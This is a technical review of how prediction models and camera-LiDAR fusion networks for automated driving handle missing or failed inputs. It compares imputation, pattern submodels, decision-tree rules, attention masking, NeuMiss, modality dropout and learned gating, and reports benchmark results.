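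Pattern submodels also divide the training data into small groups. The health study *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026) had 16 patterns, with between 1 and 243 patients each. One patient is too few to fit a useful regression, and a pattern with no examples has no submodel. According to the review *Informative presence and observation in routine health data*, when only one input can go missing, submodels are equivalent to a single regression that includes the indicator and its products with the other inputs. That regression has no fewer weights to learn.

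### Sharing weights between patterns

Stempfle, Panahi and Johansson (2022), in *Sharing Pattern Submodels for Prediction with Missing Values*, start from one set of weights for all patterns and learn a correction for each pattern:

$$f_m(x)=(\theta_{\text{obs}}+\Delta_m)^\top x_{\text{obs}}.$$

Here $\theta_{\text{obs}}$ holds the shared weights of the inputs that are present, and $\Delta_m$ holds the corrections for mask $m$. In the two-sensor example, the shared radar weight is 1 and the correction for a missing LiDAR is 0.8. Training adds a penalty proportional to the absolute size of the corrections, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. A very large penalty leaves a single model with zero imputation, while a small one lets the models for different masks differ more. Each mask also has its own unpenalized intercept, so the model can learn from informative missingness.

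For Gaussian inputs and a linear target, the ideal corrections are

$$\Delta_m=\Sigma_{\text{obs}}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{\text{obs,mis}}\,\theta_{\text{mis}},$$

where $\Sigma$ contains the covariances between inputs. The formula predicts each missing input from those present and transfers its weight to them accordingly. An input needs no correction if it is independent of the missing ones given all the others. The weight of a rear camera might therefore stay the same when a front LiDAR fails, which is why many corrections can be zero.

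Sharing helped most where data were scarce. In predicting a cognitive test score from Alzheimer's records, separate submodels explained 51% of the variance with 430 weights, while the sharing model explained 66% with 58 weights. An ordinary linear model with mean imputation also explained 66%, so the patterns of missing values hardly mattered there. On hospital data, the sharing model explained 53%, separate submodels 52% and the ordinary linear model 38%. But the experimenters had added 25 points to the target whenever one blood measurement was missing. A simple indicator can learn that fixed shift, so the linear model's lower score is weak evidence for changing the weights.

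The corrections are easy to inspect. When three protein measurements were missing in the Alzheimer's data, for example, the weight on a brain scan changed from −0.039 to −0.129, and the weight on age from 0.121 to −0.019. An engineer could check in the same way whether a braking model relies more on radar when LiDAR data is missing.

When a pattern of missing inputs never occurred in training, Stempfle and colleagues discard more inputs until the pattern matches the closest one that did. This assumes that the discarded inputs matter little, which may be false in a car. If the training data include moments when the camera, LiDAR and radar were all out, but none when only the camera and LiDAR were out, this rule could discard a working radar, the only sensor left.

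### Where a decision tree sends a missing value

A decision tree tests one input at a time, for example whether the LiDAR has at least one return from the lane. A missing reading has no answer to the test, so the tree needs a rule for where to send it. In 2008, Twala and colleagues proposed a method called "missing incorporated in attribute" (MIA), which learns the rule from the training data. As Josse and colleagues describe it, the training program compares three kinds of split at each step:

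- values up to a threshold and missing values on one side, larger values on the other
- values up to the threshold on one side, larger values and missing values on the other
- all observed values on one side, missing values on the other.

The tree-learning algorithm keeps the split with the smallest error. XGBoost uses this method and stores a default direction for missing values at each split. A developer can get the same effect with other tree software by making two copies of the input column and replacing missing values with a very large positive number in one and a very large negative number in the other.

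In the braking example, the best first split by squared error groups missing readings with "no return". The tree then estimates the risk for that group at 0.44%, the same as with silent zero imputation in training, and the car drives on. A second split separates the missing readings and gives them the correct risk of 7.5%. With log loss instead of squared error, the first split groups missing readings with returns, the estimated risk is 20.5% and the car brakes. A limit on the tree's depth or the size of its branches can therefore determine whether the car brakes.

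Once the missing readings have their own branch, later splits in that branch can use the radar differently from the rest of the tree. This provides the interaction that an additive indicator lacks. But such a model does not necessarily outperform simpler methods. Le Morvan and Varoquaux describe an earlier benchmark on large health databases in which no method was significantly better than mean imputation with indicators, although the benchmark paper recommended the trees' built-in handling because it takes little computation.

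If the LiDAR was never missing in training, sending missing readings left or right gives the same training error, so the direction depends on how the software breaks ties. Following the larger branch would be a natural choice, but in the complete braking recordings that branch is "no return", so a missing reading would get a risk of 0.02%. That prediction would look normal, with no sign that the direction was arbitrary.

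Surrogate splits, an older method, can handle this case. During training, the program looks for a test on another input, such as the radar, that sorts examples in nearly the same way as the LiDAR test. The tree uses this substitute when the LiDAR is missing. It can learn the substitute from complete recordings, but only if the two sensors are closely related. For a single split in a simple model, Josse and colleagues prove that surrogate splits do better than MIA when the inputs are strongly related and worse when they are weakly related.

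Trees that use MIA produce a prediction for any unseen combination of missing inputs, because each split has a direction for missing values. This relies on directions learned mostly from other combinations still being right for the new one. If the LiDAR and radar never failed together in training, a LiDAR split may send a case with both missing to a radar split where the two directions for missing values tied.

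### Learned "missing" vectors and attention masks

Transformers represent each input as a vector (an embedding) and combine the vectors through attention, which takes weighted averages whose weights depend on the inputs. SAINT, the transformer for tables that Le Morvan and Varoquaux tested, converts each number into a vector with a small network. If a value is missing, it uses a vector learned for that input. The vector for "LiDAR missing" can change how later layers use the radar, and can also encode that an obstacle is more likely when the LiDAR is missing.

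Twelve sensors need only twelve such vectors, so the network can accept all 4,096 patterns of missing sensors. When several sensors fail together, this works only if what the network learned about individual failures combines correctly. It may not, as in the three-sensor example, where the right correction for two failures was much larger than the sum of the corrections for each. If a sensor never failed in training, its vector is untrained, like the weight of an indicator that was always 0.

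An attention mask removes a missing input altogether. If $s_j$ is the attention score of input $j$, its weight becomes

$$a_j=\frac{(1-m_j)\,e^{s_j}}{\sum_k(1-m_k)\,e^{s_k}}.$$

Masking a missing input sets its weight to zero and raises the others so that the weights still add up to 1. Suppose the camera, LiDAR and radar have weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. If the LiDAR fails, the camera and radar each get 0.5, and the number substituted for the LiDAR reading doesn't affect the weighted average. The mask has to apply in every attention layer that could otherwise read the substitute. If every input is missing, rescaling the weights would mean dividing zero by zero, so the network also needs a default output.

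Rescaling the weights in this way amounts to assuming a value for the missing input. In the example with $y=x_1+x_2$, an attention layer could average the two inputs and a final step could double the result. With the LiDAR masked, the average is just $x_1$, so the prediction is $2x_1$. This is the same as replacing the LiDAR reading with the radar reading, as if their correlation were 1. At $r=0.8$ the mean squared error is 0.40, close to the best possible 0.36. With uncorrelated inputs it would be 2, twice the error of filling in zero. Later layers can learn to correct for this if the model is trained with masked inputs, but only for the kinds of failure that the developer included.

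A mask also removes any direct sign that an input was missing. If the absence of an input helps predict the class, the network may be unable to use that information unless it receives a missing-input flag separately. Some camera-LiDAR networks instead route the data to different expert branches depending on which sensors are working.

### NeuMiss networks

NeuMiss networks calculate the correction for each pattern from weights that all patterns share. Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues (2020), in *NeuMiss networks*, start from the best predictor for a linear target and Gaussian inputs. The difficult part is $\Sigma_{\text{obs}}^{-1}$, the inverse of the covariance matrix of the inputs that are present, which is different for each pattern. They approximate it in repeated steps:

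$$S^{(\ell)}=(I-\Sigma_{\text{obs}})\,S^{(\ell-1)}+I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which also serves as a simple starting point. Each step becomes a layer of the network. The layer multiplies its input by a matrix of learned weights and then by $1-m$, which sets the positions of missing inputs to zero. The mask thus selects the relevant part of the same matrix for every pattern.

In the three-sensor example, the series converges only if the covariances are small enough, so we divide every input by $\sqrt2$, which halves the covariances without changing the corrections. If only the camera is missing, the correction to the radar's weight starts at 0.4, then becomes 0.44 and 0.444, close to the exact value of 0.4444. If the LiDAR is missing too, the same matrix gives 0.8, 1.2 and 1.4, while the exact value is 1.6. The second series converges more slowly, but a trained network can learn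 better matrices and so needs fewer layers than the formula.

With $d$ inputs, each matrix has $d^2$ entries, or 144 for twelve inputs. The amount of training data needed also grows roughly as $d^2$, instead of doubling with each added input. The network needs no new weights for a pattern of missing inputs that was absent from the training data. It can learn how to compensate for that pattern from examples in which other sensors were missing, under the assumption that the relationships between inputs stay the same across patterns.

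The correction changes if the loss depends on the missing value itself. Suppose the LiDAR in the two-sensor example drops out mainly when its reading is near 2, with a bell-shaped probability of variance 0.36. Le Morvan and colleagues' formula for this kind of loss gives $1.4x_1+1$ as the best prediction without LiDAR, instead of $1.8x_1$. Stempfle and colleagues state their formula for any cause of missingness, but here it would still give a correction of 0.8 instead of the correct 0.4. Their fitted model can learn 0.4 from data. NeuMiss can also adapt here, because it learns its weights and constants instead of calculating them from the covariances.

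Le Morvan and colleagues tested NeuMiss on simulated data with half the values missing. With ten inputs, 100,000 examples and values missing at random, it came within 1% of the best possible score. It clearly beat the other methods when a value's chance of being missing depended on the value itself. With 50 inputs and only 20,000 examples, it overfitted and an ordinary network did slightly better. All the tests used Gaussian inputs and a linear target. *Minimax rate of consistency for linear models with missing values* (2022) shows that with other inputs, the best predictor for a given pattern of missing values can be nonlinear even when the target is linear in the complete inputs. Camera and LiDAR features are unlikely to be Gaussian, so the guarantees don't apply to a driving network, although NeuMiss could form one part of it.

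An ordinary neural network that receives the flags as inputs can learn a similar correction. A hidden unit can stay at zero while the LiDAR works and pass on the radar reading when the LiDAR's flag is 1. Le Morvan and colleagues prove that one hidden layer of this kind can match one NeuMiss layer up to a constant. The weakness of additive indicators therefore applies to linear and logistic models, not to every classifier with flags. But in their simulations, adding layers improved NeuMiss and did not improve the ordinary network.

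### How the methods compare

| Method | Changes the weights of other inputs | Uses informative missingness | Handles unseen patterns | Easy to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model with indicators | No | Yes, as a fixed shift | Adds the separate shifts | Yes |
| Reduced models | Yes | No | Yes, by training without the missing columns | If each model is simple |
| Pattern submodels | Yes | Yes | No | If there are few patterns |
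| Sharing pattern submodels | Yes | Yes | By discarding more inputs | Yes |
| Trees with MIA | Yes, in later splits | Yes | Follows directions learned from other patterns | A single small tree |
| Learned "missing" vectors | Yes | Yes | Combines vectors learned from other patterns | No |
| Attention masks | Yes, by rescaling | Not directly | Accepts any pattern, with uncertain accuracy | Partly, through the attention weights |
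| NeuMiss | Yes | Yes, in simulations | Calculates a correction from shared weights | No |

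## Losing a whole camera or LiDAR in a fusion network

A fusion network is a neural network that combines data from several kinds of sensors, here cameras and LiDAR. Li and colleagues distinguish two main designs. Networks like BEVFusion project data from both sensors onto a shared grid that shows the scene from above, called the bird's-eye view (BEV). Networks like CMT keep each sensor's features separate and use attention to collect evidence about each object. Both designs often lose much of their accuracy when a sensor is missing.

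### How two sensors end up on one grid

Ge, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MetaBEV*, build on the encoders of BEVFusion. The complete BEVFusion network works as follows:

1. An image network turns each of the six camera pictures into a coarser map of features.
2. A pixel gives the direction of an object but not its distance. The network therefore predicts a probability for each distance and spreads the pixel's features along the line of sight in those proportions.
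3. The network flattens the resulting 3D features into a grid of the ground, with a list of camera features in each cell.
4. A second network sorts the LiDAR points into small boxes (voxels) and turns them into a grid with the same cells.
5. The network joins the two lists in each cell end to end. Convolution layers, which compute each cell's output from the cell and its neighbours, then merge them.
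6. A detection head predicts the boxes from the merged grid.

Suppose a pixel shows a pedestrian 20 metres away and the network assigns a probability of 50% to 20 metres, 30% to 21 and 20% to 19. Her features then appear in three cells, although she is in only one. The LiDAR measures her distance directly, so the merging layers can use that measurement to pick the right cell.

### How zeros can erase what the cameras detect

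Suppose the software fills the features of a dead LiDAR with zeros. The effect is easiest to see in a single unit of the merging layers, with invented weights:

$$h=\max(0,\;c+3\ell-2)$$

Here $c$ is the camera evidence for a vehicle in one cell and $\ell$ is the LiDAR evidence, both between 0 and 1. If there is a vehicle and both sensors work, $c=\ell=1$ and $h=2$. In an empty cell further along the same line of sight, the camera's blur in distance may still give $c=0.5$, but $\ell=0$ and $h=0$. Subtracting 2 is useful in normal driving because it suppresses camera evidence that the LiDAR doesn't support.

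When zeros replace the LiDAR features, the vehicle's cell has $c=1$ and $\ell=0$. The sum is −1, so $h=0$, the same as for an empty road. The cameras still detect the vehicle, but this unit passes no signal to later layers. If the cameras fail instead, $h=1$, which is weaker but still positive.

The LiDAR can also affect the camera features before the two grids are combined, because some networks use LiDAR distances to place image features on the grid. In *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) present Grace-BEV, a network with two routes from image to grid, one guided by LiDAR and one using images alone. When they removed the LiDAR from the trained network and forced it to use a single route, it scored 0.0 mAP with the LiDAR-guided route and 31.6 with the image-only route. The images were the same in both cases, so the failure came from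 how the network placed their features on the grid.

### How far the scores fall

Zhang, Wang and Zuo tested seven fusion detectors that had no special training for missing sensors. Without LiDAR, none scored more than 0.1 mAP, and BEVFusion-MIT fell from 66.9 to 0.0. Without cameras, BEVFusion-MIT scored 56.2 and the other six scored between 57.3 and 62.4. TransFusion, one of the seven, picks its candidate objects from the LiDAR features and uses the images only to refine them (Yan, Liu and colleagues, *Cross Modal Transformer*, 2023), so without LiDAR it has no useful candidates.

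Partial losses also do much damage. BEVFusion-MIT scored 41.2 with only four LiDAR beams and 20.2 when the LiDAR covered only a 120-degree sector.

Ge and colleagues' tests show how much of this loss is avoidable. BEVFusion scored 0.5 mAP with zero-filled LiDAR features, while a version trained on cameras alone scored 35.6, so the images contained enough information for 35 more points than the fusion network got from them. When the cameras were missing instead, the fusion network scored 61.8 and a LiDAR-only version scored 64.7, a gap of only about three points.

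Losing the cameras does more harm than losing the LiDAR when the task is to map the road, the reverse of the pattern for obstacle detection. Ge and colleagues also had BEVFusion mark areas such as lane dividers, walkways and pedestrian crossings, and scored it by mean intersection over union (mIoU), the area where prediction and truth overlap divided by the area that either covers. The mIoU was 62.7 with both sensors, 36.7 without LiDAR and 4.1 without cameras. Paint on a road has almost no height, so the cameras matter more for this task. A car that uses one network for both tasks can therefore lose its map when the cameras fail and its obstacle detection when the LiDAR fails.

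### Modality dropout

The usual remedy is modality dropout, a training method that removes all data from one kind of sensor in some examples. Sensor dropout, by contrast, happens on the road. In a common version of modality dropout, the network gets both camera and LiDAR data in 50% of examples, only camera data in 25% and only LiDAR data in the other 25%.

If every training example includes LiDAR data, a fusion network can reduce its training error mostly through the LiDAR, so training puts little pressure on it to learn to locate objects from images. When an example contains only camera data, the network can reduce the error only by making better use of the images.

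Yan and colleagues trained their CMT network with and without the 50/25/25 split. Modality dropout raised mAP from 0.0 to 38.3 without LiDAR, from 48.7 to 61.7 without cameras, and slightly, from 69.1 to 70.3, with both sensors. Ge and colleagues made the three cases equally likely when training MetaBEV and had similar results. Its mAP rose from 2.9 to 39.0 without LiDAR and from 67.4 to 68.0 with both sensors.

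CMT and MetaBEV can both accept input from a single sensor without substituting zeros for the missing one. But both failed almost completely without LiDAR until they were trained for its absence, so an architecture that can run without a sensor may still be useless in that condition without such training.

Modality dropout helped BEVFusion-MIT much less in tests by Zhang, Wang and Zuo. It raised mAP without LiDAR only from 0.0 to 12.1, and it lowered mAP from 66.9 to 56.1 with both sensors and from 56.2 to 44.1 without cameras. Grace-BEV's designers conclude that a network needs a good camera route before it learns to combine the sensors.

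Yan and colleagues got a very different result when they trained their own copy of BEVFusion with modality dropout. It scored about 68 mAP with both sensors, 63 without cameras and 32 without LiDAR, so the low score of 12.1 is not an inherent limit of modality dropout on BEVFusion. Neither BEVFusion experiment isolates the cause of the gap, but the training schedule may explain much of it. MetaBEV's mapping score without LiDAR, for example, rose from 54.4 to 63.4 when Ge and colleagues extended training with modality dropout from 8 to 20 epochs (passes through the data).

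### How often to remove each sensor

Zhang, Wang and Zuo also varied how often they removed each sensor while training Grace-BEV on BEVFusion-MIT. Both sensors were present in half of the examples throughout:

| LiDAR removed | Cameras removed | mAP with both | mAP without LiDAR | mAP without cameras |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 50% | 67.8 | 5.2 | 60.8 |
| 10% | 40% | 68.0 | 22.1 | 62.7 |
| 25% | 25% | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |
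| 40% | 10% | 68.1 | 31.5 | 53.5 |
| 50% | 0% | 67.5 | 32.0 | 34.8 |

The clean score hardly changes, so it can't be used to detect a bad choice. Removing the LiDAR in 10% of training examples recovers much of the lost accuracy, and going beyond 25% brings no further gain. The network in the bottom row was often trained without LiDAR but never without cameras. It scored 34.8 when the cameras were missing, compared with 56.2 for the ordinary BEVFusion-MIT, so training for the loss of LiDAR had made it more dependent on cameras.

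The best split for training doesn't have to match how often sensors fail in traffic. If a LiDAR fails in one hour out of a thousand, removing it at that rate would leave too few examples without LiDAR to learn from. As in the braking example, random removal teaches the network nothing about failures that tend to happen near other vehicles. Removing only whole sensors also doesn't train it to handle a LiDAR that has lost half its beams.

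### CMT and its successors

CMT turns each position in the image features and each cell of the LiDAR grid into a token, a list of numbers for the transformer to process, instead of using the shared grid. It also adds a code for the token's position in space. An image token has no known distance, so its code describes a series of points along the line of sight. The network starts with a set of candidate points spread over the scene. Each candidate gathers information from all the tokens through attention, and the network either turns it into a box or rejects it.

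If the LiDAR fails, its tokens are absent and attention runs over the image tokens alone, much as with the attention masks described earlier. When trained with modality dropout, CMT scores almost as well as networks that never had the missing sensor. Yan and colleagues' camera-only version scores 40.6 mAP, compared with 38.3 for the fusion network without LiDAR. The LiDAR-only version scores 62.4, compared with 61.7 for the fusion network without cameras.

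Losing one of the six cameras lowers CMT's NDS by only 0.7 points on average, and by 1.1 if it is the front camera. These figures average over all directions, so the drop within the missing camera's field of view is probably several times larger.

*Robust Multimodal 3D Object Detection via Modality-Agnostic Decoding and Proximity-based Modality Ensemble* (2024) attributes CMT's remaining weakness to its decoder, the part that gathers information for each candidate. According to the paper, the decoder can't extract enough geometric information from images when the LiDAR is missing. The paper's own network, MEFormer, has a decoder trained to extract detection features from each sensor separately, which reduces its reliance on LiDAR. MoME (2025) instead uses several expert branches to cope with sensor failures.

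### MetaBEV and UniBEV

MetaBEV keeps the BEV grid but replaces the convolution that merges the two sensors. It starts with a separate grid of 180 by 180 learned vectors, one per cell. For each cell, it samples features at a few nearby points in the camera grid, the LiDAR grid or both, and adds a weighted combination of them to the cell's vector. Four layers repeat this step, and two more exchange information between cells. Each sensor has its own small network to compute the points and weights, so the camera part still works when there is no LiDAR grid to sample.

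MetaBEV scores 68.0 mAP with both sensors, 63.6 with LiDAR alone and 39.0 with cameras alone. Ge and colleagues point out that without LiDAR it beats the camera-only BEVFusion, which scores 35.6. But their table also includes a MetaBEV trained for cameras alone, with the same type of detection head, which scores 49.4. Switching to a separate camera-only network of the same design when the LiDAR fails would therefore gain about ten points of mAP, but the car would have to store a second set of weights.

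UniBEV changes the earlier step that builds the grids. According to Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) in *SB-BEVFUSION*, it builds the BEV features with deformable attention, the same kind of sampling as in MetaBEV. It then combines the sensors using normalised weights for each channel (each number in a cell's list). Essl and colleagues suspect that UniBEV does well without LiDAR because it builds the camera grid through attention, but they did not test this separately.

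### SB-BEVFusion and the availability flag

Essl and colleagues' own network, SB-BEVFusion, relies on an explicit flag for each sensor. The grids from camera and LiDAR have the same number of features per cell, so the same later layers can process either one:

$$F=\begin{cases}\tfrac12\,(F_{\text{cam}}+F_{\text{LiDAR}}) & \text{if both are available}\\ F_{\text{LiDAR}} & \text{if only the LiDAR is available}\\ F_{\text{cam}} & \text{if only the cameras are available}\end{cases}$$

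The flag prevents an easy mistake. Averaging the camera features with zeros would halve them, while passing them on unchanged keeps their usual scale. In training, the network processes every example in all three ways, so each case makes up a third of the data. On the nuScenes validation set, mAP was as follows:

| Network | Both sensors | Cameras only | LiDAR only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 1.1 | 56.4 |
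| UniBEV | 64.2 | 35.0 | 58.2 |
| SB-BEVFusion | 67.4 | 20.0 | 64.5 |

SB-BEVFusion loses only about three points without cameras, but without LiDAR it remains far behind UniBEV. One possible reason is that Essl and colleagues froze the encoders, the parts that turn raw data into grids. The camera encoder had been trained alongside a working LiDAR and could not adapt to its absence.

The flag doesn't help when a sensor is only partly usable. When Essl and colleagues severely reduced the number of LiDAR beams, the LiDAR still counted as available, so SB-BEVFusion averaged the poor LiDAR features with the camera features. Its NDS was 31.9, hardly better than BEVFusion's 30.5, while UniBEV reached 39.8.

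### Grace-BEV and the learned router

Grace-BEV replaces the flag with a learned number between 0 and 1. A small network called the router takes the average and the maximum of each LiDAR feature over the whole grid and computes a mixing coefficient $\alpha$. This determines how much each of the two image routes contributes:

$$F_{\text{image}}=\alpha\,F_{\text{guided}}+(1-\alpha)\,F_{\text{image only}}$$

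The raw LiDAR features bypass this step and join the mixed image features afterwards. A second gate multiplies every feature in every cell by its own weight between 0 and 1, so that the network can suppress the LiDAR features if they are corrupted. When the LiDAR is missing, the router alone gives 28.5 mAP, the second gate alone gives 15.5, and both together give 32.8. All three results are for networks trained with modality dropout.

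The order of training matters even more. Zhang, Wang and Zuo first train the image-only route, starting from a finished camera detector. They then freeze the encoders and train the router and the second gate with modality dropout. Finally, they fine-tune everything together. When they trained the same network in a single stage, it scored 41.6 with both sensors and 4.8 without LiDAR.

The following mAP scores all come from their tests:

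| Network | Both sensors | Without LiDAR | Without cameras |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BEVFusion-MIT | 66.9 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| BEVFusion-MIT with modality dropout | 56.1 | 12.1 | 44.1 |
| BEVFusion-MIT with Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |
| BEVFusion-AD with Grace-BEV | 69.2 | 34.7 | 65.7 |
| UniBEV | 63.2 | 33.5 | 57.1 |
| CMT | 69.7 | 37.8 | 61.0 |
| MoME | 70.3 | 40.6 | 61.4 |
| MEFormer | 70.5 | 41.0 | 62.1 |

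CMT, MoME and MEFormer keep more accuracy without LiDAR than any version of Grace-BEV, and Grace-BEV keeps more without cameras. Size alone doesn't explain CMT's lead. CMT has about twice as many parameters as BEVFusion-MIT with Grace-BEV (86.6 million against 42 million), but BEVFusion-AD with Grace-BEV has 91.4 million and still scores three points lower than CMT when LiDAR is missing. Image resolution may play a part. In their own papers, CMT uses images of 1,600 by 640 pixels, and MetaBEV, which is based on BEVFusion, uses 704 by 256, about a sixth as many pixels.

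Without LiDAR, Grace-BEV scores 32.8, almost the same as the 32.6 its camera route scored alone, with its own detection head, after the first phase of training. Grace-BEV thus prevents the collapse, but it doesn't get more out of the cameras than a plain camera detector would. Any further gain without LiDAR would have to come from a better camera route. The protection adds only 1.2 million parameters and 0.05 milliseconds per frame on a data-centre graphics card.

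### Learned gates or explicit measures of availability

A developer could also compute $\alpha$ from a simple measure of how much LiDAR data there is. Zhang, Wang and Zuo tried three: the number of points, the number of points per occupied cell, and the share of directions with at least one point. They compared these with the learned router and with fixed values of $\alpha$, using the same trained network throughout (mAP):

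| How the network sets $\alpha$ | Fewer beams | No LiDAR | Narrow LiDAR view | Lost object returns | No cameras | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Always 0 (image-only route) | 32.6 | 31.6 | 38.0 | 43.3 | 49.8 | 39.1 |
| Always 1 (LiDAR-guided route) | 0.1 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 25.3 | 61.2 | 19.4 |
| Always 0.5 | 25.6 | 24.1 | 33.7 | 42.6 | 51.6 | 35.5 |
| Number of points | 44.8 | 29.1 | 36.6 | 53.8 | 58.9 | 44.6 |
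| Points per occupied cell | 45.3 | 29.4 | 37.0 | 54.2 | 59.4 | 45.1 |
| Share of directions covered | 44.5 | 28.9 | 37.4 | 53.5 | 58.7 | 44.6 |
| Learned router | 46.9 | 32.8 | 41.1 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 48.9 |

The learned router is best in every column, but the comparison favours it. The rest of the network had trained with the router and adapted to its values of $\alpha$. The three measures replaced the router afterwards, with no further training. A fairer test would train a separate network with each measure from the start.

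The formula for the three measures is also questionable. It gives a scan $\alpha=0.88$ if the measure equals the median for clean training data and $\alpha=0.12$ if it equals the 10th percentile. One clean scan in ten therefore gets a weight of 0.12 or less on the LiDAR-guided route, perhaps because the car is on an open road with little around it to reflect the laser. A developer who knew that the LiDAR was healthy would not choose such a low weight.

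When a sensor fails completely, a correct flag does nearly as well as the router. Switching to the image-only route when the LiDAR is dead gives 31.6, which is 1.2 points below the router, although the gap in NDS is larger (35.3 against 39.9). Switching to the LiDAR-guided route when the cameras are dead gives 61.2, which is 2.4 points below the router. The router helps most when the LiDAR still partly works. With fewer beams, the router scores 46.9, compared with 32.6 for the better of the two fixed routes. This suggests using a flag for a sensor that has stopped sending data and a learned gate for one that is getting worse.

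A low $\alpha$ isn't a reliable sign that the LiDAR has failed. Zhang, Wang and Zuo state that $\alpha$ is not a calibrated estimate of LiDAR reliability, because training adjusts it only to improve detection. Its average falls from 0.81 with clean data to about 0.49 with no LiDAR, and its values for clean and badly corrupted scans overlap considerably. Software that warned the driver based on $\alpha$ would be using it for a purpose nobody trained or tested it for.

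The value of 0.49 is also hard to reconcile with the table. If the LiDAR sends no points, the router should receive the same input in every frame and return the same $\alpha$. An $\alpha$ of 0.49 should then give about the same mAP as a fixed 0.5, but the scores are 32.8 and 24.1.

### A separate gate for each place

Grace-BEV uses one $\alpha$ for the whole scene. This is too coarse when mud blocks the LiDAR on the left but not on the right, because the network has to treat the image features on both sides alike. The second gate can partly correct for this in each cell, and Grace-BEV still held up better than plain BEVFusion-MIT when LiDAR returns vanished from regions around objects. In the most severe version of that test, it scored 59.8 mAP, compared with 50.9 for BEVFusion-MIT. The paper names a router whose values vary by location as a next step.

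*MambaFusion* already has a gate $g$ for each cell. A small network computes it from the sensor features and from signs of reliability, including the density of LiDAR points, the spread of the estimated camera depth, occlusion and the distance from the car. The network also estimates the variance of each sensor's features in that cell, and the camera's share of the result is approximately

$$w_{\text{cam}}=\frac{g/\sigma^2_{\text{cam}}}{g/\sigma^2_{\text{cam}}+(1-g)/\sigma^2_{\text{LiDAR}}}.$$

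Suppose, for example, that $g=0.5$ and the camera's variance at night is four times the LiDAR's. The camera then gets a 20% share. In a neighbouring cell where the LiDAR is blocked and the variances are reversed, the camera gets 80%.

However, the gate comes late in the network. In the step before it, the camera and LiDAR features exchange information through attention, and the formula for the camera side takes its values from the LiDAR. A low LiDAR share therefore can't keep all corrupted LiDAR data out of the result. MambaFusion also trains with 15% modality dropout, which probably makes the earlier layers more robust.

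MambaFusion keeps 85.2% of its mAP without cameras, compared with 67.3% without LiDAR. If these percentages refer to its headline score of 74.9, it reaches about 64 without cameras and 50 without LiDAR. These scores aren't comparable with those in the tables above, partly because the network uses a sequence of eight frames. On a separate benchmark of corrupted data, it scored only 46.0 when the LiDAR lost part of its field of view. That is less than the 50 implied for losing the LiDAR completely, possibly because modality dropout had trained the network on missing LiDARs but not on partly blocked ones, although the two tests may differ in other ways.

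### When a bad sensor is worse than none

A corrupted sensor can make a fusion network less accurate than a network that uses only the good one. Mohan (2026), in *Perception Beyond the Visible*, calls this a recurring failure in panoptic segmentation, which assigns every LiDAR point or pixel to a class and, where applicable, to an individual object. According to his summary, sensor failures and calibration drift can lower leading methods' panoptic quality, the usual score for this task, by 5 to 16 points. His own method estimates how uncertain the image features are and gives unreliable ones less weight. It loses 1.2 points under sensor failures, compared with about 5 for a strong competitor.

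The simulated snow in Zhang, Wang and Zuo's tests suggests that the same thing happens in object detection. They compared the fusion detectors with CenterPoint, which uses LiDAR alone (mAP):

| Snow severity | CenterPoint (LiDAR only) | BEVFusion-MIT | BEVFusion-MIT with Grace-BEV |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 54.7 | 59.4 | 61.0 |
| 2 | 43.1 | 48.8 | 51.6 |
| 3 | 28.5 | 28.1 | 31.8 |
| 4 | 11.9 | 7.0 | 12.1 |
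| 5 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Cameras help BEVFusion-MIT in light snow, but they no longer make a difference at snow level 3, and at level 4 the network does worse than CenterPoint, which uses only LiDAR. DETR3D, a camera-only detector, dropped to 3.1 at level 3 and 0.0 at level 4, so by then the pictures contained almost nothing useful. The comparison with CenterPoint is inexact because it is a different detector from BEVFusion's own LiDAR branch, but it does mean that a car can lose accuracy by continuing to use a camera that is still sending pictures.

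Choosing the better sensor is also not enough when both sensors detect very little. At level 4, even the best of these three networks scores 12.1, down from 68.3 in clear conditions. Excluding the camera input at that level would help BEVFusion-MIT, but the detections would still be too poor to drive on.

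## Occluded road users and gaps in tracked histories

A car uses other road users' recent positions to predict where they will be a few seconds later, whereas object detection deals with one moment at a time. If a van hides a cyclist for half a second, her history still has a gap after she reappears, and the software can flag it. A pedestrian who has been behind the van all along has no history, so there is no record to flag.

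### How a track stores its gaps

After each frame, a program called a tracker matches the new detections to the road users it is already following and adds their new positions to their histories, or tracks. A trajectory predictor, usually a neural network, uses the last few seconds of each track to forecast the next few. At ten frames a second, two seconds of history contains 20 positions per road user.

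Tracked histories of vehicles often have gaps. In *Multi-scale Temporal Fusion Transformer for Incomplete Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) found that only 37.13% of the vehicle tracks in KITTI, a well-known set of driving recordings, were complete. They treated a vehicle as missing whenever it was labelled "mostly occluded" or "fully occluded". A good detector will find some of the mostly occluded vehicles, so the true share of complete tracks may be higher.

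Predictors therefore store a validity flag for each time step. In many of them, the flag is 1 for a valid step and 0 for a missing one, the reverse of the mask $m$. The flag is necessary because the software usually fills a missing position with zeros. Suppose frames are a tenth of a second apart, and a cyclist riding at 5 m/s is 30, 30.5 and 31 metres ahead in the first three frames and missing from the fourth. If the network treats the zeros as a real position, the cyclist appears to have jumped 31 metres in a tenth of a second, to the origin of the coordinates, which is often the car's own position.

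A jump like that is easy to catch, but many predictors use the distance moved since the previous frame instead of the position, and there a zero means standing still. If four of the cyclist's last ten steps are missing and filled with zeros, her average speed appears to be 3 m/s instead of 5, which is believable. Repeating her last known position has a similar effect. Fujii, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2022), in *A Two-Block RNN-based Trajectory Prediction from Incomplete Trajectory*, warn that a network can treat such a fill as a person who has stopped.

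### Networks that work around missing steps

A transformer can use the flags to mask missing steps in its attention layers, just as it can mask a missing sensor. Transformers already use such masks because the tracks in a batch must have equal length. If a car was first detected 0.8 seconds ago, for example, the software pads its track with twelve empty steps and masks them. The same masking can cover a gap in the middle of a track. Each remaining position carries a code for its time step, so the network can still distinguish neighbouring positions 0.4 seconds apart from those 0.1 seconds apart.

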